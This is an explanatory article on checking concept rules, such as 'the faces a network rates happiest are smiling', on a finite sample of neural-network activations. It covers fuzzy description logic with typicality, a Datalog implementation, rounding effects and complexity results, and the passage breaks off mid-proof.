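# Checking Concept Properties of Neural Networks on a Finite Sample of Inputs

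## What does it mean to check a concept property on a finite sample?

A concept property of a neural network is a rule, stated in terms a person would use, that links features of an input to each other or to the network's output. For a network that recognises traffic signs, "anything red and octagonal is a stop sign" is such a rule. One way to check the rule is to run the trained network on a fixed set of inputs, record the numbers it produces, and work out from them whether the rule holds. Logicians call this kind of procedure model checking. Computer scientists at several Italian universities developed the version for neural networks in a series of papers in the early 2020s.

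Such a check is useful because accuracy, the usual measure of a network, does not show which features go with the answers. It is just the share of test inputs the network answers correctly. A network that labels emotions in photographs could score well because it labels smiling faces happy, or because it labels well-lit faces happy and the happy people in that collection tend to stand in good light. Alviano, Bartoli and colleagues (2023), in *A Conditional and Multi-preferential Approach to Verification and Explanation of Neural Network*, treat the rules that hold as a partial description of what the network has learned. These rules describe associations, so even if every face rated happy is smiling, the smile may not have caused the rating.

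As Albarghouthi (2021) observes in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, there is no mathematical definition of recognising a cat, which is why people train networks to do it. So nobody can prove a whole cat recogniser correct, but people can still write down particular properties that a good one should have.

### Units and their names

A trained network is a mathematical function from one vector of numbers to another. Albarghouthi's smallest example has a single input x, a node that computes 2x + 1, and an output node that replaces negative results with zero, so the network computes max(0, 2x + 1). Practical networks stack many such operations in layers. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, writes one layer as f(Ax + b). The layer multiplies the incoming vector x by a matrix of weights A, adds a vector of constants b, and applies a fixed function f. The result is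 the input to the next layer. Training sets the weights and constants, and a sample check does not change them.

Each number in a layer's output is the activation of one neuron, or unit, for the given input. Input units hold the values that enter the network, output units hold its answer, and hidden units are in the layers between. A classifier usually ends in a softmax function, which turns the final numbers into one value between 0 and 1 for each class, with the values adding up to 1. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) use "unit" more broadly, for any single number computed from the input, including weighted combinations of neurons. They also write a unit's activations over a finite set of inputs as a vector with one entry per input, and a sample check works on these vectors.

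A rule about smiling needs a unit that stands for smiling. Designers give some units a meaning from the start. Bartoli, Botta and colleagues (2022), in *Model Checking Verification of MultiLayer Perceptrons in Datalog*, trained a network to sort faces into surprise, fear, happiness and anger, so one of its output units stands for happiness. A separate program, OpenFace 2.0, first measures the contractions of facial muscles, which psychologists call action units, and the network receives their intensities instead of pixels. One of these inputs, au12, is the intensity of the pull on the corners of the lips that makes a smile. The rule "the faces the network rates happiest are smiling" therefore has a unit for each of its concepts, an output unit for happiness and an input unit for smiling. This rule is the running example from here on.

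Hidden units do not come with labels. *Network dissection*, the method presented in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), compares the activity of each hidden unit with a range of visual concepts. It found units that match "tree" in networks that nobody had taught about trees. Many units are hard to label, though. In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026), 32 of 64 hidden units received a stable label, which required the unit to activate for at least 80% of images showing the labelled concept. This is partly because a network with more independent concepts than neurons cannot reserve a neuron for each. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) describes the usual result, in which a concept is spread over several neurons and a neuron carries several concepts.

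A concept detector avoids this problem. It is a small model, often linear, trained to read a concept from the activations of a whole layer. Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, attach detectors to a trained network as extra outputs without changing its original weights. A rule can then refer to a detector's output as it would to a neuron's activation. A sample check assumes, without testing, that the detector tracks the concept it is named after, such as redness or smiling.

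Once concepts have names, people can write many kinds of rules about them. The stop-sign rule comes from Dankworth and Schwalbe, who pair it with the necessary condition that a non-octagonal sign is not a stop sign. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024) gives the example that an image with metal and wheels but no ears must be classified as a truck or a car. The simplest rules relate two concepts, C and D. *From Common Sense Reasoning to Neural Network Models through Multiple Preferences* (Giordano, Gliozzi and Theseider Dupré, 2021) distinguishes two kinds. A strict inclusion, written C ⊑ D, means that all instances of C are also instances of D. A typicality inclusion, such as the running example, means that the typical instances of C are instances of D. It is written T(C) ⊑ D, where T selects the inputs that belong to C most strongly.

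### Model checking, with a table in place of a machine

A formula of logic is true or false only relative to a structure, meaning a set of objects and the facts about them. "Every number has a larger one" is true of the whole numbers and false of the set {1, 2, 3}. Model checking decides whether a given formula is true in a given structure. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis recall in their Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking* (2009), that this puzzled logicians in the early 1980s. The logicians were used to asking whether a formula is true in at least one structure (satisfiability) or in every structure (validity), and had not thought of truth in a single given structure as an interesting problem.

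In the familiar engineering use, the structure is the state space of a circuit or a program, which is a graph whose nodes are the states the system can be in and whose arrows are the steps between them. The formula describes behaviour over time, for example that two processes never enter a critical section together. The graph can be very large, because n processes with m states each can produce mⁿ combined states, and much of the field's work has gone into handling this growth.

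For a neural network, the structure is much simpler. It is a table with one row for each input in a finite sample, Δ, and one column for each named unit. Each cell holds that unit's activation for that input, and there are no transitions between states. Bartoli and colleagues used the test set of 1,194 images as Δ, and checking a rule about happiness and smiling requires only two columns.

The two uses share a name and a definition, but their structures differ in coverage. A circuit's state graph is meant to contain every state the circuit can reach, so if the graph is accurate, a formula true in it is true of everything the circuit can do. The table contains only the inputs that somebody chose to put in it. Model checking gives an exact answer about the table, but the word "verification", common in both literatures, can easily suggest that the answer covers the whole network.

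### Truth degrees

The cells of the table hold numbers like 0.83, but classical logic allows only true and false. A cut-off at 0.5 would convert each number to true or false, but it would put faces at 0.49 and 0.51 on opposite sides. Fuzzy logic keeps the numbers by giving each statement a truth degree between 0 (totally false) and 1 (totally true). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* explains, the degree of a compound statement depends only on the degrees of its parts.

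Bartoli and colleagues take the activation of a unit as the truth degree of its concept. If the happiness unit produces 0.9 for a photograph, "this face is happy" is true to degree 0.9. This requires activations between 0 and 1. Softmax outputs meet the requirement, but a hidden unit that computes max(0, x) may well produce 7, so its activations have to be rescaled first. Treating a softmax value as a truth degree also differs from treating it as a probability, as people often do. The truth degrees of "happy" and "smiling" determine the truth degree of "happy and smiling", whereas the probability that a face is both also depends on how the two are correlated.

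Which number they settle on depends on the choice of logic. The main rules used for sample checks come from Gödel logic, and the chief alternative is Łukasiewicz logic. Take a face that is happy to degree a = 0.9 and smiling to degree b = 0.6:

| Statement | Gödel rule | Value | Łukasiewicz rule | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | the smaller of a and b | 0.6 | a + b − 1, but at least 0 | 0.5 |
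| a or b | the larger of a and b | 0.9 | a + b, but at most 1 | 1 |
| if a then b | 1 if a ≤ b, otherwise b | 0.6 | 1 − a + b, but at most 1 | 0.7 |
| not a | 1 − a | 0.1 | 1 − a | 0.1 |

For "not", the Gödel column uses 1 − a, which Bartoli and colleagues substitute for Gödel's own negation. Gödel's negation gives 1 when a is exactly 0 and 0 otherwise, so a face that is "smiling" to degree 0.01 would be "not smiling" to degree 0, whereas 1 − a gives 0.99.

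A rule about every input in Δ takes the lowest truth degree found in any row. (Over an infinite set the definition uses the infimum, the greatest number that lies below or at all the values.) To turn the result into a pass or a failure, the person checking picks a threshold α and asks whether the degree reaches it. Four invented faces show how much hangs on the choice of rule and logic:

| Face | Happiness | Smiling | "If happy then smiling", Gödel | The same, Łukasiewicz |
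|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |

Under the Gödel rules, the strict inclusion "happy faces are smiling" has degree 0.05 on this sample because of face 3, which is hardly happy at all. Gödel's "if a then b" drops from 1 straight to b as soon as a exceeds b, however small the excess. The Łukasiewicz version decreases gradually as the excess grows, and it gives the strict inclusion degree 0.70. If the rule covers only the happiest face, face 1, its degree is 0.60 in both logics. One practical attraction of typicality inclusions is that faces that are barely happy can no longer lower the rule's degree.

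### Three questions that sound alike

"Are the happiest faces smiling?" can be a question about the photographs in the sample, about most photographs of the same kind, or about every input the network could receive. Let r(x) stand for the truth degree of a rule at input x, and X for the set of all possible inputs. The question about the sample is whether

∀x ∈ Δ: r(x) ≥ α,

where ∀ means "for all". The question about every possible input has the same form with a different set:

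∀x ∈ X: r(x) ≥ α.

The question about most inputs of a kind concerns the probability that r(x) ≥ α when x comes from the source that will supply the network's inputs, so it is not a "for all" statement. It has no definite meaning until someone specifies that source.

A small network from Bollig's lecture notes shows how much the answer can depend on which inputs are checked. It has two inputs, three hidden units and one output, and it outputs 3.049 for (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). Suppose someone conjectures that the output always lies within 0.25 of the larger input. This conjecture is about numbers rather than concepts, but the logic is the same. It holds if Δ consists of those three inputs, but it is false over all pairs of numbers, because the network outputs 10.853 for (10, 0). Working through the weights shows that, for inputs between 0 and 40, every failure occurs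 where the first number is more than eleven times the second. Whether the conjecture holds for most inputs in that range therefore depends on how often the data contain such lopsided pairs.

Model checking on the table shows whether the property holds on Δ, but not whether it holds for most inputs or for every possible input. A pass is evidence about most inputs, and its strength depends on the size of the sample and how it was drawn. Checking every possible input requires a method that does not go through inputs one at a time. Formal verification can cover an infinite set at once, and the entailment check of Alviano and colleagues covers all the units of the network and its whole space of (discretised) input values. These methods also cover inputs that will never occur, such as the combinations of muscle contractions in the emotion network's X that no human face could produce.

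If a strict inclusion fails on the sample Δ, it also fails on X, because the face that breaks the rule is in X too. A typicality inclusion can fail on Δ and still hold on X, because "happiest" means happiest in the set being checked. The happiest of the 1,194 photographs may be much less happy than the happiest input in X, so the rule may not apply in X to a frowning face that refutes it on the sample.

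## How is a trained network turned into a model on which rules can be evaluated?

A table of inputs and activations contains the numbers needed to evaluate a rule, but it does not define "typical". Evaluating the rule "the faces the network rates happiest are smiling" requires defining which rows count as the happiest and how to calculate the rule's truth degree from them. Laura Giordano and Daniele Theseider Dupré, of the University of Piemonte Orientale, and their colleagues developed both definitions within description logic, a family of logics for stating how categories relate.

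In description logic, the structure on which a rule is true or false is called an interpretation. For a trained network it is the table of activations, and its domain, the set of objects, is the sample Δ. If C_k is the concept name of unit k, and y_k(x) is that unit's activation for input x, a single equation defines the interpretation:

C_k(x) = y_k(x).

The Gödel rules then give the degrees of compound concepts. The calculation does not use the network's weights, so *A preferential interpretation of MultiLayer Perceptrons in a conditional logic with typicality* (Alviano, Bartoli and colleagues, 2023) describes the approach as model-agnostic. The paper's definition also covers networks with loops, whose activations keep changing after the input arrives. It assumes that such a network settles into a stable state for each input, and it uses the activations in that state.

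Once every input has a degree, each concept C puts the inputs in order:

x <_C x′ if and only if C(x) > C(x′).

This reads "x is more typical of C than x′". If C is the name of unit k, the condition is y_k(x) > y_k(x′). The two signs point in opposite directions because the most normal things are lowest in the order in the older logics that this work builds on. Inputs with equal degrees tie, and because Δ is finite, at least one input always has the highest degree. T(C) selects the inputs with the highest degree, as long as that degree is above 0.

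### Where "typical" comes from

One penguin makes "all birds fly" false. People still infer from "birds normally fly" that a particular bird flies, and they drop that conclusion when they learn the bird is a penguin. Classical logic cannot represent this, because adding a premise in it never cancels a conclusion. In 1990 Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor published a semantics for statements with "normally" that orders possible situations, or worlds, from more to less normal. As Alviano, Giordano and Theseider Dupré restate the definition in *Temporal Many-valued Conditional Logics* (2024), "normally, if A then B" holds when B is true in all the most normal worlds where A is true.

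Giordano, Gliozzi, Olivetti and Pozzato applied the idea to description logic in 2007. In their version, the order ranks individuals instead of worlds, and the operator T selects the most typical members of a category. "Birds normally fly" becomes T(Bird) ⊑ Fly, and a flightless bird is a counterexample only if it is among the most typical birds.

A single typicality order is too coarse for individuals who belong to several categories. *Weighted defeasible knowledge bases and a multipreference semantics* (Giordano and Theseider Dupré, 2020) gives an example in which Tom is more typical than Bob as a student but less typical as an employee. Its semantics therefore gives each concept its own order. Questions about typical employed students involve both orders, so the semantics merges them into a global order, in which x comes ahead of y if x is ahead for at least one concept and behind for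 none. The version with truth degrees does not need this merger, because "student and employee" has its own degrees, which order the individuals directly.

The first neural networks treated this way, also in 2020, were self-organising maps, which place similar inputs near each other on a grid. An input's typicality there depends on how far it is from a category. Multilayer networks came next, and their connection to typicality was through weighted sums. Giordano and Theseider Dupré had been attaching weights to typicality inclusions to show how much each property counts. In an example from Alviano and colleagues, flying adds 20 to a bird's score, and having wings and having feathers add 50 each. A bird with all three scores 120, and one with wings and feathers that does not fly scores 100, so it is less typical.

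A unit in a network computes the same kind of weighted sum from its incoming activations. A connection from unit j to unit k with weight w_kj can therefore stand for the inclusion T(C_k) ⊑ C_j with that weight. Alviano and colleagues prove that, if every unit has a name, each row of the table satisfies

C_k(x) = φ_k(Σ_j w_kj C_j(x))

for every unit k with incoming connections. Here φ_k is the fixed function that the unit applies to its sum, and the unit's added constant counts as a weight on an extra input that always equals 1. They also prove the converse, that any table satisfying these equations records possible states of the network. This is the sense in which the table is a model of the network: it satisfies the weighted inclusions that describe the network's connections. The entailment check reasons from those inclusions.

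### Two readings of T

The group has defined T in two ways. In the 2022 paper by Bartoli and colleagues, typicality is all or nothing:

T(C)(x) = 1 if C(x) is above 0 and no input in Δ has a higher degree, and 0 otherwise.

Alviano and colleagues replaced this with a graded reading, in which a typical input keeps its own degree:

T(C)(x) = C(x) if C(x) is above 0 and no input in Δ has a higher degree, and 0 otherwise.

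Both readings select the same inputs, but they put different values into the "if" part of the rule. The rule "typical happy faces are happy", which should be trivially true, shows the reason for the change. Suppose the happiest face in the sample has degree 0.97. Under the all-or-nothing reading, the rule compares 1 with 0.97, and Gödel's "if a then b" gives 0.97, so the rule is not fully true. Under the graded reading, it compares 0.97 with 0.97 and gets 1.

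Logicians call this property Reflexivity. It is one of six postulates in Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor's approach to reasoning with "normally". Alviano and colleagues show that the graded reading, combined with the Gödel rules, satisfies all six in every interpretation, and hence in every table. Some rules therefore need no separate check. For example, if "typical happy faces are smiling" and "typical happy faces have raised cheeks" both hold to degree 1, the And postulate guarantees that "typical happy faces are smiling and have raised cheeks" does too.

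Under Łukasiewicz logic, two simple rules can be fully true while the rule that combines them is not. If the happiest face in a sample is happy, smiling and raising its cheeks, each to degree 0.8, then "happy implies smiling" and "happy implies raised cheeks" both get 1 − 0.8 + 0.8 = 1. "Smiling and raised cheeks" has degree 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, so "happy implies smiling and raised cheeks" gets only 1 − 0.8 + 0.6 = 0.8.

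Another postulate, Cautious Monotonicity, holds for rules of degree 1 but not for lower thresholds, even under the Gödel rules. It would allow someone who knows that typical happy faces smile and have raised cheeks to conclude that typical happy-and-smiling faces have raised cheeks. Two invented faces show how this can go wrong at a threshold of 0.6:

| Face | Happy | Smiling | Raised cheeks | Happy and smiling |
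|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Face 1 is the typical happy face, and it counts as both smiling and having raised cheeks, but the typical happy-and-smiling face is Face 2, whose cheeks are barely raised. Most thresholds of practical interest are below 1, so this inference needs to be checked on the table.

The graded reading also has a drawback, since a rule about happy faces can hold perfectly on a sample with hardly any happiness in it. With Gödel's "if a then b", a typical input passes if D(x) reaches the threshold α or if D(x) is at least as large as C(x). If the happiest face in a sample is happy to degree 0.35 and smiling to degree 0.40, "typical happy faces are smiling" holds to degree 1 under the graded reading and to degree 0.40 under the all-or-nothing one. The two readings can disagree at a threshold α only if the highest degree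 of C in the sample is below α, so it is worth reporting that degree with the result. In the emotion network, the happiest faces have degree 1 after rounding, and the choice of reading made no difference to the rules about happiness.

### Checking one rule

A program checks whether T(C) ⊑ D ≥ α holds, meaning that the inclusion has truth degree at least α, by going through the table as follows.

1. It computes C(x) for every input x in Δ, combining columns if C is a compound concept.
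2. It finds the highest of these values and keeps the inputs that have it, provided the value is above 0.
3. It computes D(x) for the inputs it has kept.
4. It tests whether D(x) ≥ α for each of them. Under the graded reading, an input also passes if D(x) ≥ C(x).

The rule holds if every input passes the last step. The other inputs need no test, because T(C) has degree 0 for them and an "if" part of degree 0 makes the statement fully true. The rule therefore also holds, vacuously, if no input belongs to C. The running time is polynomial in the size of the table and the rule.

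The language also allows rules with "≤ α", which are easy to misread. The degree of an inclusion is its lowest value over all inputs, so a single input can bring it down to α. For example, one typical happy face that doesn't frown is enough to satisfy the rule T(happy) ⊑ frown ≤ 1/5, even if all the others frown strongly. Under the all-or-nothing reading, the correct rule for checking that no typical happy face frowns to a degree above 1/5 is T(happy) ⊑ ¬frown ≥ 4/5, where ¬ means "not".

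### Rounding, worked through on five faces

Activations are decimals with many digits, so exact ties are rare and T(C) will often select a single input. Bartoli and colleagues therefore first round each activation to the nearest of the values 0, 1/n, 2/n, ..., 1, where n is a whole number they choose, and round down if it is exactly halfway between two values. They chose n = 5 because people who code facial muscle contractions by hand use a scale of five intensities, plus absence. The cut-offs are then 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and rounding changes an activation by at most 0.1.

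The Gödel rules keep values on this scale, because taking the smaller or larger of two multiples of 1/5, or subtracting one from 1, gives another multiple of 1/5. The Łukasiewicz rules also keep values on the scale. A third common fuzzy logic uses multiplication for "and", which can give values that are not on the scale, such as 3/5 × 3/5 = 9/25.

Here are five invented faces with n = 5. The last two columns give each face's value for the typicality inclusion, under the all-or-nothing reading, and for the strict one:

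| Face | Happy | Smile | Happy, rounded | Smile, rounded | T(happy) ⊑ smile | happy ⊑ smile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.97 | 0.82 | 1 | 4/5 | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| b | 0.93 | 0.41 | 1 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 |
| c | 0.88 | 0.75 | 4/5 | 4/5 | 1 | 1 |
| d | 0.35 | 0.10 | 2/5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| e | 0.04 | 0.65 | 0 | 3/5 | 1 | 1 |
| Lowest value | | | | | 2/5 | 0 |

After rounding, faces a and b tie for happiest, so both are typical. The rule T(happy) ⊑ smile holds at 2/5 and fails at 3/5, because b smiles only to degree 2/5. The graded reading gives the same result, since the highest degree of happiness is 1. The strict rule happy ⊑ smile fails even at 1/5 because of face d, although d is not especially happy.

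Without rounding, only *a* is typical. Its smile has degree 0.82, so the typicality inclusion holds at 3/5. The strict rule still fails at 1/5, because its value at *d* is 0.10.

Whether the rule holds at 3/5 thus depends on n, which determines the rounding. With n = 10, face a rounds to 1 and face b to 9/10, so a is the only typical face and the rule holds at 3/5 again. A coarse scale makes T(C) more inclusive, which can be an advantage because a rule about one photograph is fragile. In the emotion network's test set, with n = 5, all 255 images with a happiness output above 0.9 count as typical. But the rounding thresholds are fixed, so face c is left out even though its happiness output is only 0.05 below b's, while a face at 0.91 would tie with one at 1.00.

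Rounding also shifts the threshold. On the rounded table, "smile ≥ 3/5" means an activation above 0.5, so a typical face with a smile of 0.51 passes with rounding and fails without it. Anyone who reports a result at k/n should therefore also state n, and repeating the check with a larger n is an easy way to see whether the result is stable.

The sample check does not need rounding, since the steps in the previous section work just as well on raw activations. The scale is finite partly because of the entailment check, which reasons about all possible interpretations. With infinitely many truth degrees, this reasoning can be undecidable, meaning that no program can always settle the question, and Alviano and colleagues give this as their reason for using finitely many values. They also prove that the rounded semantics approximates the exact one more closely as n grows, if the functions involved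 are continuous.

### The check as a Datalog program

Bartoli and colleagues carry out the check in Datalog, a programming language of facts and if-then rules. A solver, in their case Clingo, derives everything that follows from these. Each row of the table becomes a fact containing the rounded activations, multiplied by n to make them whole numbers. Face b is input number 2 and has a happiness of 5/5 and a smile of 2/5, so its fact is `individual(2, 5, 2)`. The property to check is also a fact, here `formula(r1, impl(t(happy), smile), 3)`, where r1 is the property's name and 3 stands for the threshold 3/5.

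The program then works out values of the form `eval(F, X, V)`, which means that formula F has value V for input X. It starts with the named concepts and builds up to compound ones. Leaving out a condition that only limits which formulas the solver considers, the rule for typical inputs is:

```
typical(X, C) :- eval(C, X, N), N != 0, hasmaxval(C, N).
```

The sign `:-` means "if" and the commas mean "and". Input X is typical of C if C has a non-zero value N for X, and N is the highest value that C has anywhere in the sample. N is the highest if some input has the value N and the solver cannot derive that any input has N + 1 or more. The second condition requires negation. Programs with this kind of negation can have several models or none, for example if a statement depends on its own negation. This program has no such circular dependencies, so it has exactly one model, which corresponds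 to the rounded table.

Another rule finds the counterexamples:

```
notok(X, Name) :- formula(Name, F, Val), ind(X), eval(F, X, V), V < Val.
```

The condition `ind(X)` means that X is one of the inputs. The rule makes X a counterexample to the named property if the property's value for X is below the threshold. For r1 the solver derives `notok(2, r1)`, since face b has value 2 and the threshold is 3. It derives `ok(r1)` only if there is no counterexample. If a property fails, the derived counterexamples identify the inputs responsible. Someone can then look up the photographs to see whether the network rated an unsmiling face as happy or the software that measures the muscles missed a smile.

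The 2022 program gives every typical input the value n, which is the all-or-nothing reading. For the graded reading, it must give each typical input its own value, and Alviano and colleagues found the program easy to adapt.

### An average over the typical inputs

A single odd photograph can make a typicality inclusion fail, and the result does not distinguish one counterexample from a hundred. Bartoli and colleagues therefore also compute a conditional probability, P(D | T(C)). They use a definition of probability for fuzzy concepts by Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, in which the probability of C is the average of its degrees, weighted by how likely each input is:

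P(C) = Σ_x C(x) p(x).

The conditional probability is P(D | C) = P(C and D) / P(C). If all inputs in Δ are equally likely and T(C) is either 0 or 1 for each input, P(D | T(C)) is the average of D(x) over the typical inputs. For the five faces, this average is (4/5 + 2/5) / 2 = 3/5.

The Datalog program computes the average value of the typical inputs by dividing the sum of their values by the number of inputs. Because it works with whole numbers, it multiplies the sum by 1,000 before dividing to keep three decimal places. In the example, it computes 1,000 × 6 / 2 = 3,000, which stands for 3.000 fifths.

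This number is the average degree to which the typical happy faces smile, not the percentage of them that smile. Of the two typical faces, a smiles to degree 4/5 and b to degree 2/5, so half of them reach 3/5. The average is exactly 3/5 even though the rule fails at 3/5, because a's broad smile makes up for b's faint one. The two results are most useful together, since the list of counterexamples shows the exceptions and the average shows the general tendency.

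The same formula works without T. On the rounded table, P(smile | happy) is the sum of the smaller of the two values for each face, 10/5, divided by the total happiness, 16/5, which gives 0.625. Face d alone gives the strict rule happy ⊑ smile its degree of 0, but it has little weight in the average because its happiness of 2/5 is only an eighth of the total.

### What the language leaves out

The rules can combine concepts with "and", "or" and "not". T can appear on either side of an inclusion and can also apply to a compound concept. For example, T(happy and smile) selects the faces for which the smaller of the happy and smile values is highest. In the rounded table these are a and c, so c is a typical happy-and-smiling face even though it is not a typical happy face.

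Alviano and colleagues do not allow T inside another T, which rules out T(T(happy) and smile), "the broadest smiles among the happiest faces." A user could still get the answer in two runs, first finding the happiest faces and then using them as a new, smaller Δ.

A more serious restriction is that a rule can only compare the concepts of one input at a time. A rule cannot state, for example, that of two faces, the one that smiles more gets the higher happiness score, or that a slightly darker copy of a photograph gets the same label. Description logics normally use roles to express relations between objects. Alviano and colleagues, for example, use the role hasParent to write the rule that anyone with a tall parent is tall. The interpretation built from a network contains no roles, because each activation belongs to a single input. Rules therefore cannot express the robustness properties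 that much of formal verification deals with, which require that small changes to an input do not change the answer.

The basic version does not represent time either, so it cannot describe how a network with loops reaches its stable state. *Many-valued Temporal Weighted Knowledge Bases with Typicality for Explainability* (Alviano, Botta and colleagues, 2024) adds the operators "next", "until", "eventually" and "always". Each concept has a degree for each input at each time step, and T selects the typical inputs separately at each step. Under the Gödel rules, "eventually smiling" takes the highest degree of smiling from the current step onwards, and "always smiling" takes the lowest. For a network with loops, an extra condition requires the activations at step t + 1 to follow from those at step t, so the sequence of tables shows how the network's state changes. The paper contains no experiments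 and leaves a Datalog check for temporal properties to future work.

The group developed the logic further in 2025. *A framework for Conditional Reasoning in Answer Set Programming* (2025) combines answer set programming, the kind of logic programming that Clingo was built for, with a form of typicality that uses several orders at once. In *Temporal Conditional Reasoning with Weighted Knowledge Bases* (December 2025), Alviano, Giordano and Theseider Dupré return to two truth values, true and false, and use weighted rules to decide which situations are typical at each time step. To rank situations for "student and employee", they take the smaller of a situation's two scores, much as Gödel's "and" does with truth degrees. They suggest applying the logic to the possible runs of a business process, but have not yet developed proof methods for it. Their companion paper, *A Temporal, Deontic, Conditional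 Logic with Typicality*, adds obligations and permissions.

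## Why does the check run in polynomial time, and what does that bound leave out?

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input. Computer scientists use this as a rough dividing line between problems that stay manageable as they grow and problems that get out of hand. The sample check is on the manageable side. Bartoli and colleagues state that checking T(C) ⊑ D ≥ α on the rounded table takes

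O(|Δ| × (|C| + |D|) × n)

steps. Here |Δ| is the number of inputs in the sample, |C| and |D| are the lengths of the two concepts, and n is the number of steps on the truth scale, so n = 5 for the scale 0, 1/5, ..., 1. The O means that the formula leaves out constant factors. Each quantity appears only to the first power, so a sample twice as large takes about twice as long.

### Counting the steps

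Bartoli and colleagues do not write out a proof, but the steps are easy to count for an example such as the rule T(happiness) ⊑ au1 ⊔ au6 ⊔ au12 ⊔ au14, where ⊔ means "or". In words, typical happy faces show raised inner brows, raised cheeks, a smile or dimpled cheeks. Here C is happiness, a single name, so |C| = 1. D is the right-hand side, which has four names and three "or"s, so |D| = 7. The emotion network's test set has 1,194 faces, of which 255 are typical happy faces.

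| Step | Operations in the example | In general, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Compute C for every input | 1,194 | inputs × length of C |
| Find the highest value | 1,193 | inputs |
| Pick out the inputs that have it | 1,194 | inputs |
| Compute D for the typical inputs | 255 × 7 = 1,785 | inputs × length of D |
| Compare each result with α | 255 | inputs |
| Total | 5,621 | |

The last column assumes the worst case, in which every input is typical. Its entries add up to |Δ| × (|C| + |D|) + 3|Δ|, and the 3|Δ| term does not change the O bound.

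The factor n comes from the Datalog program, which treats the truth degrees as separate values. To find the highest degree, for example, it goes through the scale and derives whether some input reaches each value. Allowing n steps for every operation gives a loose upper bound, and a program that compares numbers directly does not need the factor.

The check runs in polynomial time because it involves no search. A concept of length 7 has at most seven parts, including the concept itself, and each part has exactly one value for each input.

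Alviano and colleagues state the general result in Proposition 5. A program can decide whether a table satisfies C ⊑ D θ α, where θ is ≥, ≤, > or <, in time polynomial in the sizes of the table and the rule. Each T in the rule adds one more search for a highest value. Strict inclusions need no such search, but the program may have to compute D for every input.

### Only the named units matter

The emotion network has 17 inputs, hidden layers of 1,800, 1,200 and 600 units, and 4 outputs, for a total of 3,621 units. A table with 1,194 rows and a column for each unit would have about 4.3 million entries. If only the inputs and outputs have names, the table has 21 columns and 21 × 1,194 = 25,074 entries. As Alviano and colleagues point out, checking a single rule takes even fewer entries, because the program reads only the columns for the names in C and D, of which there are five in the example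 above.

The hidden units affect the result only through the numbers in those five columns, which the network produced before the check began. A network a thousand times larger would therefore not slow the check. The entailment check would take longer on a larger network because it has to account for every unit and weight.

The size of the network matters when someone fills in the table. Each connection costs one multiplication per input, so one run of the emotion network takes

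17 × 1,800 + 1,800 × 1,200 + 1,200 × 600 + 600 × 4 = 2,913,000

multiplications. All 1,194 faces together take about 3.5 billion, roughly 600,000 times the 5,621 operations of the check. This is still only a few seconds' work for an ordinary computer, and one table serves for any number of rules. It is also polynomial, being the number of inputs times the number of weights. But the bound of Bartoli and colleagues starts from a finished table, so it doesn't include this cost, or the cost of running OpenFace on every photograph beforehand.

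The bound also leaves out the time needed to find rules worth checking. Seventeen action units can form 2¹⁷ − 1 = 131,071 "or" combinations, which gives 524,284 candidate rules for the four emotions, even without "and" or "not". Each additional action unit roughly doubles the number. Bartoli and colleagues avoided this search by taking their candidates from psychologists' findings about which muscles go with which emotions. They note that where people know less in advance, the results could be more useful but also harder to find.

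### Samples that cover every input

The bound is polynomial in the size of the sample, and nothing in it limits how large the sample has to be. Suppose someone wants Δ to contain every possible input, so that a pass on the sample is a pass everywhere. With 17 action units and six values for each (0 to 5), there are

6¹⁷ ≈ 1.7 × 10¹³

combinations. A computer that runs the network on a million inputs a second would need about 196 days to go through them. The test set of 1,194 faces covers at most one combination in 14 billion.

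In general, m features with v values each have v^m combinations, which is exponential in m. An eighteenth action unit would extend the 196 days to more than three years. With seventeen units and a finer scale of n = 10, which gives eleven values per feature, the same computer would need about 16,000 years. Checking every combination is infeasible for networks that take pixels, because there are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, a number with 237 digits.

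Even checking all 6¹⁷ combinations would not cover the network's real inputs. OpenFace measures intensities on a continuous scale, and two faces that round to the same combination can get different outputs.

Comparing several inputs at once also requires more computation, though the increase is less drastic. The logic of the sample check cannot express the rule that whichever of two faces smiles more gets the higher happiness score, but a program could test it on the table. The test set has 1,194² pairs, or about 1.4 million. A rule about three faces at a time involves 1.7 billion triples. A rule that compares k inputs takes up to |Δ|^k evaluations, which is polynomial for any fixed k but soon becomes impractical for large samples. Some rules have shortcuts. For the rule about smiles, a program can sort the faces by smile and go through the list once, checking that happiness never falls.

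### Why the question about all inputs is hard

A method that reasons about the network's weights does not have to list the inputs. Complexity theory shows how much time such a method could save in the worst case. The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time. "Does this rule have a counterexample?" is a natural candidate, because the counterexample is itself the proof. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm for one of them would yield one for all of them, but nobody has found one. The class coNP contains the questions for which every "no" has a short proof, such as "Does this rule hold for every input?"

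Wurm's 2025 paper *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* proves that deciding whether a rule has no counterexamples is coNP-complete for networks of ReLU units, which compute max(0, z) from a weighted sum z. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is therefore NP-complete. Wurm's rules have an "if" part about the input and a "then" part about the output, for example "if au12 is below 0.1, happiness is not the network's top answer". The result holds even when both parts only restrict numbers to intervals. It also covers rules with general linear conditions and rules of the form "if at least three of these five conditions hold".

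The proof shows that ReLU units can encode logical choices. It starts from 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3SAT instance is a list of clauses, each joining three variables or negated variables with "or". The problem is to find true-or-false values for the variables that make every clause true. Wurm turns the list into a network as follows.

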